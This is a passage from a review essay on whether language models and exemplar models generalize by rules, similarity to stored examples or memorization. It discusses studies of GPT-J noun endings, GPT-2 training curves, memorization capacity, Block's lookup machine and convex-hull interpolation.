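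### Does word frequency rule out rules?

GPT-J might still use a rule for regular endings such as *-ish* and similarity only for variable ones, as in the dual-route theory of past tenses. Hofmann and colleagues tested this on nouns that GPT-J had seen. On the traditional view, a speaker who has a rule for *-ness* does not store "selfishness", so the word's frequency should not matter.

Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the training text, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun. The preference was stronger for nouns that occur more than 100 times than for those that occur at most 10 times. This was true for all 12 prompts and all ten endings, including the most regular ones, so GPT-J had evidently retained information about particular regular nouns. The researchers conclude that it handles none of the endings by rule.

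That conclusion goes too far. Training rewards a language model for giving common words higher probabilities, so the model can be expected to learn how common "selfishness" is whether or not it also learns a rule. The finding is evidence against the idea that regular words leave no record of their own, but a network could retain the words it has seen and still use a rule for those it hasn't. The invented adjectives are better evidence about new words, but the results for the regular endings fit both accounts. One small hint against a strict rule is that GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity" with one of the prompts.

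The frequency effect was also larger for variable endings. Hofmann and colleagues explain this by similarity. If all the words like "selfish" take *-ness*, they are enough to determine its ending, and the word's own frequency adds little. Frequency matters more when similar words take different endings. Part of the pattern may come from measuring the effect as a percentage increase in confidence. GPT-J was already more confident about rare nouns with regular endings, so the same absolute gain would be a smaller percentage increase for them.

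### People count words, GPT-J counts occurrences

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives, and tested GPT-4 by asking it directly which noun it preferred. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority of the speakers on the two variable endings.

| Compared with people | *-ive* | *-ous* |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, types | 0.76 | 0.64 |
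| Rules, types | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Exemplars, tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Rules, tokens | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| GPT-J | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Both kinds of model match people's choices more closely when they count each distinct word once, however often it occurs. This agrees with earlier research, in which people were more likely to extend a pattern when more distinct words showed it. GPT-J's choices, by contrast, fit a model that gives common words more weight.

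The exemplar model's lead over the rule learner is only two of 50 adjectives for *-ive* and four of 50 for *-ous*, so the results are weak evidence about whether people use rules or exemplars. The gap between people and GPT-4 is much larger. But the volunteers came from a university community, and much of GPT-J's training text came from the web, so some of the disagreement may reflect different vocabularies. The newest model in the comparison was GPT-4, from 2023, so current models may generalize differently.

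A second comparison set GPT-J's word probabilities against existing ratings of how familiar people find English words. Among rare words, people rate those with recognizable parts, such as "precancellation", as more familiar than those without. GPT-J did not give such words higher probabilities, and its probabilities followed word frequency much more closely than people's ratings did. Hofmann and colleagues take this as further evidence that GPT-J does not organize its knowledge around types. The evidence is weak because a word's probability is supposed to reflect how often it occurs, so a model could recognize every part of "precancellation" and still correctly treat it as rare.

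### Two meanings of "exemplar-based"

Chan and colleagues found that transformers were entirely rule-based when they answered from their weights, but Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J, also a transformer answering mainly from its weights, uses no rules for these nouns. The findings are compatible because the researchers mean different things by "exemplar-based". Dasgupta, Chan and their colleagues use it for relying on many features when one would be enough, while Hofmann and colleagues use it for choosing by similarity to particular known words.

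A calculation with the generalized context model shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose the model stores every dax and fep from training, with equal numbers of each, as in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiments. With equal attention to colour and shape, a mismatch on either feature multiplies similarity by 0.3. With the same sensitivity but all attention on colour, a colour mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.09 and shape has no effect.

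| Attention | Chance of "dax", zero-shot | Chance of "dax", partial exposure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Colour only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |

(With equal attention, partial exposure still leaves "dax" slightly ahead, because there are twice as many green diamonds as purple circles.) Both versions store every example and classify by similarity, yet the second counts as perfectly rule-based. Conversely, a linear model that stored no examples saw its score rise clearly above 0 when Dasgupta and colleagues gave it an extra feature, the product of the two coordinates. A penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero brought the score back to 0.

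The score therefore can't show whether a network relies on stored instances, and neither can the match between GPT-J and the exemplar model. In their preprint, Hofmann and colleagues named "similarity operations on stored exemplars" as the likely mechanism, but the abstract of the journal version refers only to "analogy". The later wording is safer because Ashby and Rosedahl's connection model makes the exemplar model's predictions from sums that it builds up during training. GPT-J's weights could hold something similar, with each occurrence of "manipulativeness" slightly strengthening *-ness* for all similar adjectives.

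A more direct test would be to train a small language model with and without "manipulativeness" and its closest relatives in the training data, and compare its choices for "pepulative". A difference would show that those words affect the choice, but not that the model had stored them as separate records.

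## Can training curves show whether memorization or abstraction comes first?

Researchers tested most of the networks described so far after training had finished. Barsalou's argument that behaviour alone cannot show when people average their experiences applies to finished networks too. But researchers can also save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and see what it learns first. If a network treats "give" and "sell" alike before it has learned anything that distinguishes them, it could not have found what the verbs share by comparing separate records of them, because it would not yet have had any.

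Researchers who study children use similar reasoning. Some think children begin with general patterns, because they can use the structure of a sentence to interpret a verb they have never heard, and because they say things like "you can't happy me". Others think children begin with particular expressions, because they often use a verb only with the nouns and structures they have heard with it. In both cases, the argument from order holds only if knowledge of individual items is really absent at first, and not just too slight for the researchers' measure to detect.

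### Verb classes in GPT-2

*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) applies this reasoning to GPT-2 small, a language model with about 125 million weights. Jian and Manning used 450 checkpoints from a training run of 400,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. They compared 35 verbs such as "give" and "sell", which take a recipient after "to", with 36 verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk", which take a destination. They cut off real sentences after "to the", recorded the probability of every next token, and averaged these probabilities for each verb.

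They then measured how far apart two verbs' predictions were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D(P,Q)=H\Big(\frac{P+Q}{2}\Big)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

Here *P* and *Q* are the model's next-token probabilities after each of the two verbs, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and about 0.69 if they share no tokens. Item-level learning begins when the distance between verbs in the same class starts to grow. Class-level learning begins when verbs are reliably further from verbs in the other class than from those in their own.

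The two classes separated about 50 steps before verbs within a class began to diverge. Jian and Manning also compared verbs like "speak" and "meet" with verbs like "spray" and "smear", all followed by "with". In this comparison, the classes began to separate at the same time as verbs within a class began to diverge. In both comparisons, verbs in the same class kept diverging until the end of training, long after the difference between classes had peaked.

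A second experiment, on transitive verbs and relative clauses, also found class-level differences as soon as any differences appeared. But the network learned relative clauses at around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give". It therefore learned patterns that applied to more than a single verb but not to all verbs.

To see what a learner that stores instances would do, Jian and Manning counted the words that occurred near each verb in GPT-2's training text, and treated the amount of text counted as training time. In this baseline, individual verbs diverged first and verb classes separated later, the reverse of the order in GPT-2. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 tends to learn abstractions first.

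The lead is small, and it appeared in only one of the two comparisons between verb classes. Also, sentences with "give" usually mention the thing given before "to", while those with "go" don't, so the network might separate the classes by these other words without having learned much about the verbs. Using the same sentence for every verb would control for this.

### Learners that share nothing between verbs

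Houghton and Kapatsinski asked whether a learner with no abstractions could also show the class-first order. Their simulated learners keep a separate tally for each verb and never use one verb's tally to predict another's. Houghton and Kapatsinski call these learners exemplar models, but exemplar models in the usual sense compare items with one another, which these learners can't do.

The simulations used 71 verbs and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words. In one version, all the verbs shared 10 of these, verbs in the same class shared another 25, and the remaining 15 belonged to one verb or at most two. The learner estimates the probability of word *t* after verb *v* from its count of that word:

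$$\hat P_v(t)=\frac{\text{count}_v(t)+k}{n+kV}$$

Here *n* is the number of words the learner has observed after the verb, *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and *k* is a smoothing value added to every count. Jian and Manning's baseline used the same method with *k* = 0.5. A low *k* makes the learner very sensitive to each observation. With *k* = 0.001, the first word it observes after a verb gets a probability of 0.50, compared with only 0.002 when *k* = 1.

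Houghton and Kapatsinski used a relative test for the onset of class-level learning and an absolute threshold for the onset of item-level learning. Class-level learning begins when at least 10% of verbs pass a test of whether their distances to the other class rank above their distances to their own. Multiplying every distance by ten would not change the result of this test. Item-level learning begins when the average distance within classes stays above 0.01 for three checkpoints in a row.

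The table shows how often each kind of learning came first. The last row is for a learner whose estimates move smoothly from equal probabilities towards each verb's true probabilities, without random variation.

| Smoothing value | Class first | Item first | Same time | Neither detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
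| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| No chance variation | 85% | 12% | 0% | 3% |

The smooth learner shows most clearly how the two criteria produce the class-first order. Suppose that early in learning, verbs in the same class are typically 0.001 apart and verbs in different classes 0.002. These distances later grow to 0.004 and 0.008, then to 0.016 and 0.032. The ranking is the same throughout, so the class criterion can be met at the first point, but the item criterion is not met until the third. Yet the learner had item-level knowledge from the start, because only that could have separated verbs in the same class by 0.001.

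With very little smoothing, chance reverses the order. If *k* is 0.001, two verbs that happen to have different first words are already 0.34 apart, far above the threshold. These early distances mostly reflect which words came first, so verbs in the same class are not yet reliably closer together. If *k* is 1, the same two observations put the verbs only 0.0002 apart, and the words that a class shares can affect the ranking before chance differences reach the threshold.

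The order therefore can't show by itself that a learner forms abstractions first. Jian and Manning also tried only one smoothing value, so their baseline shows what one memorizer does with this text, and a memorizer with a different value might show the opposite order. In the simulations, the value at which the order switched also depended on the data, rising from about 0.5 to between 3 and 5 when some verbs were much more frequent than others. The missing control is to run the same baseline on the same text with a range of smoothing values.

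Houghton and Kapatsinski's explanation may not apply exactly to GPT-2. Jian and Manning judged the onsets in their main experiment from plots, and the threshold of 0.01 comes from their second experiment. A curve must still rise visibly before anyone can judge its onset by eye, so the same problem could arise, but its size is unknown. Houghton and Kapatsinski say they could not check this because GPT-2's checkpoints are not public, but Jian and Manning describe them as freely available, so someone could probably apply both criteria to them.

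Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge that their simulations also don't show that GPT-2 is a memorizer. They cite evidence that transformers combine what they learn about a word with what they learn about similar words, and argue that this need not count as abstraction. That is reasonable, since exemplar models also combine information from similar items. But if GPT-2 does this, it is quite unlike their simulated learners, which keep what they learn about each verb separate.

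A more direct test would use word combinations missing from the training data. Researchers could remove every sentence in which "airport" follows "flee to the", then check when the network starts to predict "airport" there anyway. A learner that keeps separate tallies would never predict it, whatever its smoothing value.

### How much a network can memorize

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) seem to give the opposite account. They write in their abstract that models "memorize until their capacity fills" and then begin to generalize.

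They separate what a model knows about its particular training data from what it knows about data of that kind in general. To do this, they compare the model with a reference model that stands in for the general knowledge, usually one trained on much more data. A model that gives a passage the probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, so a better prediction means a shorter code. The amount memorized is the number of bits the trained model saves beyond the reference:

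$$\operatorname{mem}(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\;p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If a passage takes 40 bits to encode with the reference model and 25 with the trained one, the trained model has memorized 15 bits of it. If it takes 45 bits with the trained model, the memorization score is 0.

Morris and colleagues measured how much small transformers can memorize by training them on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network with 6.9 million weights could hold about 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 strings.

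Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text. Predictions for new text got worse as the size of the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the training set exceeded that capacity. They mention one possible explanation, that a model without room to store each passage separately has to use what the passages have in common. With the largest training sets, models given the first 32 tokens of a passage completed training passages correctly about as often as new ones, so general knowledge was enough to explain the training text they reproduced.

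These results compare separate models trained on datasets of different sizes, rather than following one model through training. Morris and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that capacity affects how much a model ends up memorizing, but their main comparison doesn't show whether memorization comes first. To find out, they would need to plot performance on new text over the course of each run.

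### The score that a grammar can justify

Wang and colleagues made that comparison with their artificial language. The language has 60 words in six groups of ten. Each sentence has one word from each of groups A to E, in that order, and a word from group U at the beginning or end. They trained three small transformers on half of the 100,000 possible combinations of words from groups A to E, and tested them on some of the others.

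Each sentence's score is the number of bits the network needed to encode it, minus the number needed by a baseline that has learned nothing. The baseline gives all 60 words equal probability in each of the six positions, so it needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that has learned only the grammar gives two million sentences equal probability, so it needs log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits. Its score is 20.93 − 35.44 = −14.51, the best average score possible from the grammar alone. If training sentences score lower than this on average, the network must also have learned something about which combinations were in training.

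The table compares these two learners with one that knows the grammar and gives 99% of the probability to the training sentences.

| What the learner knows | Score on training sentences | Score on unseen sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The grammar | −14.51 | −14.51 |
| The grammar and the training sentences | −15.50 | −8.87 |

In all three networks, the scores for training and unseen sentences first fell together towards −14.51. The smallest network's scores stayed close to that value. The other two networks later favoured the training sentences at the expense of the unseen ones. By the end, the largest gave almost all the training sentences a higher probability than almost all the unseen ones.

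These networks began to generalize long before they had memorized much, which is evidence against the idea that networks must fill their capacity first. The result is still consistent with what Morris and colleagues measured. Recording which half of the combinations was in the training set takes about 100,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, and using a rough count of the weights, the three networks could hold about 7,000, 105,000 and 750,000 bits. The smallest had far too little capacity to memorize the training set, the middle one had barely enough, and the largest had plenty. This matches how much each network eventually favoured the training sentences, although Morris and colleagues did not measure capacity in networks as small as the first two.

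Wang and colleagues also looked at how a network represents a category. In another artificial language, words from group M always came before words from group N. The researchers averaged the network's representations of all the M words, which gave something like a prototype of the category, and put this average into a sentence in place of a word. Early in training, the largest network predicted an N word after the average, although no real word had that representation. It stopped doing so only after more than 600 passes through the training data, and it still gave N words a fairly high probability after real M words.

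### What the early curves leave open

The early overlap between the two scores is weaker evidence that the networks had memorized nothing. In the first 100 steps, a network had been trained on fewer than a quarter of the combinations counted as training examples, so most of them were as new to it as the unseen ones. A separate comparison, which used only sentences the network had already been trained on, showed almost no preference for them at step 5,000. But even perfect memory of the training set could improve the average score by only 1 bit, compared with 14.51 bits for learning the grammar, so slight early memorization would be hard to see. Similarly, Houghton and Kapatsinski's smooth learner had item-level knowledge before that knowledge was large enough to count.

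The later decline may have little to do with how large language models normally train. By the end, the networks had trained on the full dataset 128 times and on each combination 2,560 times, without dropout or a penalty on large weights to discourage memorization. Language models usually train on most of their text only a few times.

The language also made generalization likely to come first, because training tends to reduce the largest errors soonest and learning the grammar saved far more bits than memorizing could. Other data might produce a different order. Sabatelli's networks lost and then recovered exceptions, which suggests that there need not be a single order. Training on only 500 of the combinations would be a useful control. Learning the grammar would still save 14.51 bits, but memorizing the training set could save up to 7.6 bits more, so early memorization should be much easier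 to detect.

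## When is an answer built from stored examples generalization, and when is it recall?

Even if researchers knew exactly what a network had retained, they would still have to decide whether an answer that depends on it counts as recall or generalization. The clearest case of recall is an imaginary machine that contains only stored answers, which the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The machine is meant to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

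People can type only a finite, though enormous, number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagined programmers listing every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. After the judge's reply, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

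Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of it. He compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

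One objection is that nobody could build the machine. By one rough estimate that Block discusses, it would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. One could change the definition to require that a system avoid this explosion in size, but Block says this would concede his point, because the definition would then depend on how the system works inside.

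### How far a stored answer reaches

The programmers of Block's machine covered every case it has to handle, but an exemplar model also has to classify new cases, as the learner did when it met a wren after storing a hundred other birds. The model's records alone can't provide the answer, so it also depends on its similarity function.

A learner that uses similarity can store far fewer entries than a complete lookup table. If items have 20 features with two possible values each, there are 1,048,576 possible items, and a complete table needs an entry for each. Suppose each stored item also determines the answer for any item that differs from it on at most two features. Each entry then covers 211 items, and the learner could need as few as about 5,000 well-chosen entries, though probably somewhat more because their coverage would overlap. If each entry covers items that differ on up to three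 features, it covers 1,351 items, and the minimum falls below 800.

An exemplar model generalizes when its similarity function extends stored answers to new items and the categories are arranged so that those answers are correct. If sensitivity is very high and the model guesses whenever nothing matches, it becomes a lookup table. Lower sensitivity lets it apply stored answers to less similar items, but this helps only if nearby items have the same answer. Under the odd-or-even rule that the small transformers learned, copying a label to an item one step away would always be wrong.

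Freeborn draws a similar contrast in terms of compression. A lookup table records every detail, while a system that has found a real pattern can describe the data more briefly. On this view, memorization is the extreme case in which a system's description of the data grows with the number of examples, no matter how simple the underlying pattern is.

Exemplar models are an awkward case for this view because their store also grows with every example, but they can still compress the labels. Suppose 1,000 items each have one of two equally common labels. Listing the labels takes 1,000 bits. If an exemplar model, using only the items it has already stored, gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, encoding the labels takes about 0.15 bits each, or 152 bits in total. The model would save nothing if the labels were random.

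Freeborn also describes memorization as success that depends on accidental details of the training sample. By this standard, the learner with the hundred birds has not just memorized, since it would probably also have called the wren a bird if it had stored a different hundred. The two standards usually agree, but I think the second is more useful for exemplar models because it concerns the answers and not the size of the store.

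Freeborn mainly asks whether deep learning systems understand anything. He proposes that a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks the property without memorizing it, has a stable connection to the thing, and can be used to derive predictions. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and Freeborn credits the astronomer Tycho Brahe with some and Johannes Kepler with more. Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations, while Kepler could derive its positions from an ellipse. Freeborn thinks neural networks often have real but "fractured" understanding, made up of many pieces that each work locally. An exemplar model is closer to Brahe than to Kepler, which limits its answers but doesn't mean they are recall.

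### Is interpolation enough?

Some researchers think that Brahe's method, with enough data, explains most of what brains and networks do. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that both succeed by fitting very large numbers of examples and interpolating between them. This approach, which they call direct fit, needs no explicit model of the process that generated the data and can use methods as simple as averaging or finding the nearest neighbour.

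They illustrate it with a network of about 180,000 weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave with inputs between −5 and 5. The network predicted new points in that range about as well as the true formula would, but failed on inputs from −15 to −5 and from 5 to 15. A second network learned to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second. It could continue waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second, which the researchers had left out of training, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6.

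Hasson and colleagues do not regard this as a serious weakness, because a learner can train on a wider range. They replaced the sine wave outside the original range with an irregular curve and retrained the first network on the whole range. The network then predicted new points well across the whole range. Someone who had learned the sine formula from the middle would have been wrong everywhere else, because the formula no longer held there.

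Direct fit works, however, only if the world has a stable structure and the learner samples it densely and widely. The network also needs enough dimensions to represent what it learns, a suitable objective, and regularization to stop it from fitting noise. Later simulations in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* suggest that direct fit is a workable way to learn to see. They do not show that animals learn this way, and vision is probably the kind of task that suits direct fit best. Hasson and colleagues accept that models of this type at the time fell short on some higher-level thinking.

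Critics argue that intelligence requires going beyond the training data. Freeborn describes an example from Gary Marcus, who used only even numbers to train a network to repeat the number it was given. The network succeeded on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones, whereas a person would quickly see the rule.

Whether an answer counts as interpolation depends on the features as well as the examples. On the number line, 5 lies between 4 and 6, so the error looks like a failure to interpolate. But if the network receives the numbers in binary, 4 is 100, 5 is 101 and 6 is 110. Every even number ends in 0, so a network trained only on even numbers has never had to produce a 1 in the last place, and 5 is not between 4 and 6 in that feature space.

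### Almost everything is outside the training data

The mathematical version of "between" is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a flat surface, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as predicting for a point inside the hull and extrapolation as predicting for one outside it. The paper argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull.

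They cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions *d* grows, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of *N* others only if:

$$N>\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion points. The reason, according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional cube, for example, over 99.99% of the volume is within a twentieth of a side length of the surface, so a new point is nearly always further out than the training points in some direction.

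Balestriero and colleagues found the same thing with real images. Using features from a network trained on ImageNet, they checked how many CIFAR test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 92% with 10 of the features, 21% with 20, and 0% with 30. Because networks classify such images well, the researchers concluded that being inside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will generalize.

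This is a good objection to the claim that networks succeed only inside the hull, but it matters much less for exemplar models, which depend on distance. In the 5-4 categories, the prototype 1111 is outside the hull of the training items because each item has at least one 0, so no average of them can be 1 on every feature. By this definition, people who put 1111 in category A were extrapolating, even though it differs from each of four members of A on only one feature. An animal 80 centimetres tall is inside the hull of the five stored birds but 66 centimetres from the nearest one.

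*Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all the test photographs it considers fall outside the training hull, but that the extent of the extrapolation is "significant yet limited". François Chollet, whose view Freeborn discusses, suggests that the relevant interpolation happens on a lower-dimensional surface where natural data lie. A network could unfold that surface so that nearby points on it have similar answers.

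*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) offers some evidence for this. Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to find a simpler space underlying the activity of several networks' last hidden layers. Better networks had lower-dimensional spaces, and most test items fell inside the hull of the training items in those spaces. But compression can make points look as if they are inside a hull when they aren't. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner is inside the hull of the others, but common methods for plotting data in two dimensions made many of them look as if they were. Bonnasse-Gahot also concludes that being inside the hull doesn't seem to be what matters, so the two sides agree on that point.

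### Is storing exemplars a theory of concepts?

People use concepts for more than classifying new items. Murphy (2016), in *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?*, accepts that exemplars matter in some categorization judgments and in experiments on learning categories. But he argues that no one has proposed exemplar explanations for several important findings about concepts, and concludes that there is no exemplar theory of concepts in a broad sense.

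Metapsychology's review of *The Big Book of Concepts*, his earlier textbook, names some of the findings he thought exemplar theory explained less well. One is the basic level of categorization, the tendency to call something a "dog" before calling it a "mammal" or a "poodle". Others concern induction (what people infer about one kind of thing from another) and how infants learn concepts. For example, someone can read that birds have hollow bones without remembering the bones of any particular bird, and an exemplar theorist has to explain where that knowledge is stored.

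The best reply is that reading the sentence is also an experience, and it leaves a trace the person can retrieve when thinking about birds. Hintzman allowed for this when he said that thoughts about typical birds leave traces like any others. Exemplar theorists can also point to the range of tasks such models now cover. *Instance memory models as a general computational framework for exploring language processing* (Johns, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) lists memory, language, attention, learning, action and decision-making as well as categorization.

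I think the reply only partly succeeds. A trace of a general statement is a stored abstraction, even if the memory system treats it like any other trace. A long list of successful applications also doesn't explain the particular findings Murphy had in mind. Each of those would need a worked-out model.

### Three differences between exemplar models and networks

In most experiments, researchers supply the features that an exemplar model uses. *A Multiple Definitions Model of Classification Into Fuzzy Categories* notes that researchers typically vary the items along dimensions defined in advance, such as size, hue and shape. A neural network instead learns its features from the same examples it later uses to answer.

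A training example can therefore help a network in two ways. A photograph of a zebra might teach the network to detect stripes, and it might also teach it that animals like this are zebras. If removing the photograph from the training set lowers accuracy on another zebra, the network may have lost either contribution. An exemplar model with fixed features can lose only the second. People are in between, because they already have most of the features they use in an experiment but can also learn new ones during it.

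Networks also have no separate record of each example to inspect, so comparing them with people supports claims about how their answers depend on their examples, but not about how they store them. A network can still behave like an exemplar model, as Ashby and Rosedahl's connection model shows.

The third difference is that the rock experimenters made their near-copies deliberately and knew which images they resembled, while researchers may not know whether a test question has a near-copy in training text collected from the web. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test questions have near-copies, and a model gets 95% of those right but only 50% of the rest. Its overall score is 59%, which overstates how well it would do on new questions by 9 points. Removing exact matches would not solve this, because a copy with a few words changed could still help the model.

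### Four tests

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking what would happen to an answer if the examples or the test item were different. They can do this in at least four useful ways.

A lookup table that holds only the training items fails on both near-copies and distant items. If a network does better on near-copies, as people did with rocks, it is probably using particular examples, but it still applies their answers to new items. If it does equally well on distant items, it has probably learned something that applies more widely. The main weakness of this comparison is that researchers have to choose a measure of distance. Items that look far apart to them may be close together in the network's features; the binary numbers are an example of the reverse. Distant items may also be harder, so a fair comparison needs a second network that did not train on the originals. If that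 network does just as well on the near-copies, the originals don't explain the difference.

Influence scores test how an answer to a new item changes when a supporting example is deleted. If the answer changes, it depended on that example, though the network need not have had a separate record of the example.

If deleting a stored example doesn't change the answer, the result is harder to interpret, because other examples may have taken its place. Suppose an exemplar model has five stored items that each have a similarity of 0.8 to a new one. The rest of their category adds 0.2, and the other category has a total of 0.4. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.91. Deleting one of the five lowers the probability only to 0.89, even though the model uses nothing but stored examples. Deleting all five lowers it to 0.33. Researchers therefore need to remove whole groups of similar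 examples. Hasson and colleagues predict that a face-recognition network trained without East Asian faces would do poorly on them, even though the full network recognizes people it has never seen. If accuracy stayed high after such a deletion, that would be good evidence that the network had learned a more general pattern.

**New combinations of familiar features.** If a learner has seen red circles, red squares and blue circles, a blue square is new only as a combination. A correct answer shows that the learner can go beyond the whole items it has seen, but not that it has learned a rule, because an exemplar model can often get such items right too, particularly if its attention weights suit the category.

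The test is more informative when the closest training items point to the wrong answer. The small transformers that learned the odd-or-even rule passed such a test. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network that has seen every feature separately may have learned to rely on combinations of features because those were reliable in training, as the tests with partial exposure suggest.

**Changing irrelevant features.** If moving a cow from grass to sand changes a network's answer, the network may have memorized a detail from one photograph, or it may be relying on the general association between cows and grass. Freeborn describes shortcuts like this association as the wrong kind of compression. They summarize the training data well but miss what makes something a cow. To distinguish memorization from a shortcut, researchers can make the same change to training items and new ones. The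 change should affect answers on the training items more if the network memorized particular photographs, and should affect answers on both if it uses a shortcut.

If changing an irrelevant feature of a problem doesn't change a network's answer, the network may have learned to ignore that feature, but it may also be ignoring features that matter. So researchers should change those too. Suppose Anna buys 12 apples and eats 5. Changing her name should leave the answer at 7, and changing 12 to 15 should make it 10. A network that still answers 7 after the second change is probably repeating a stored answer to a very similar problem. People made much the same mistake in Allen and Brooks's experiment, where they sometimes put a new cartoon animal in the wrong category because it looked like one they had already seen.
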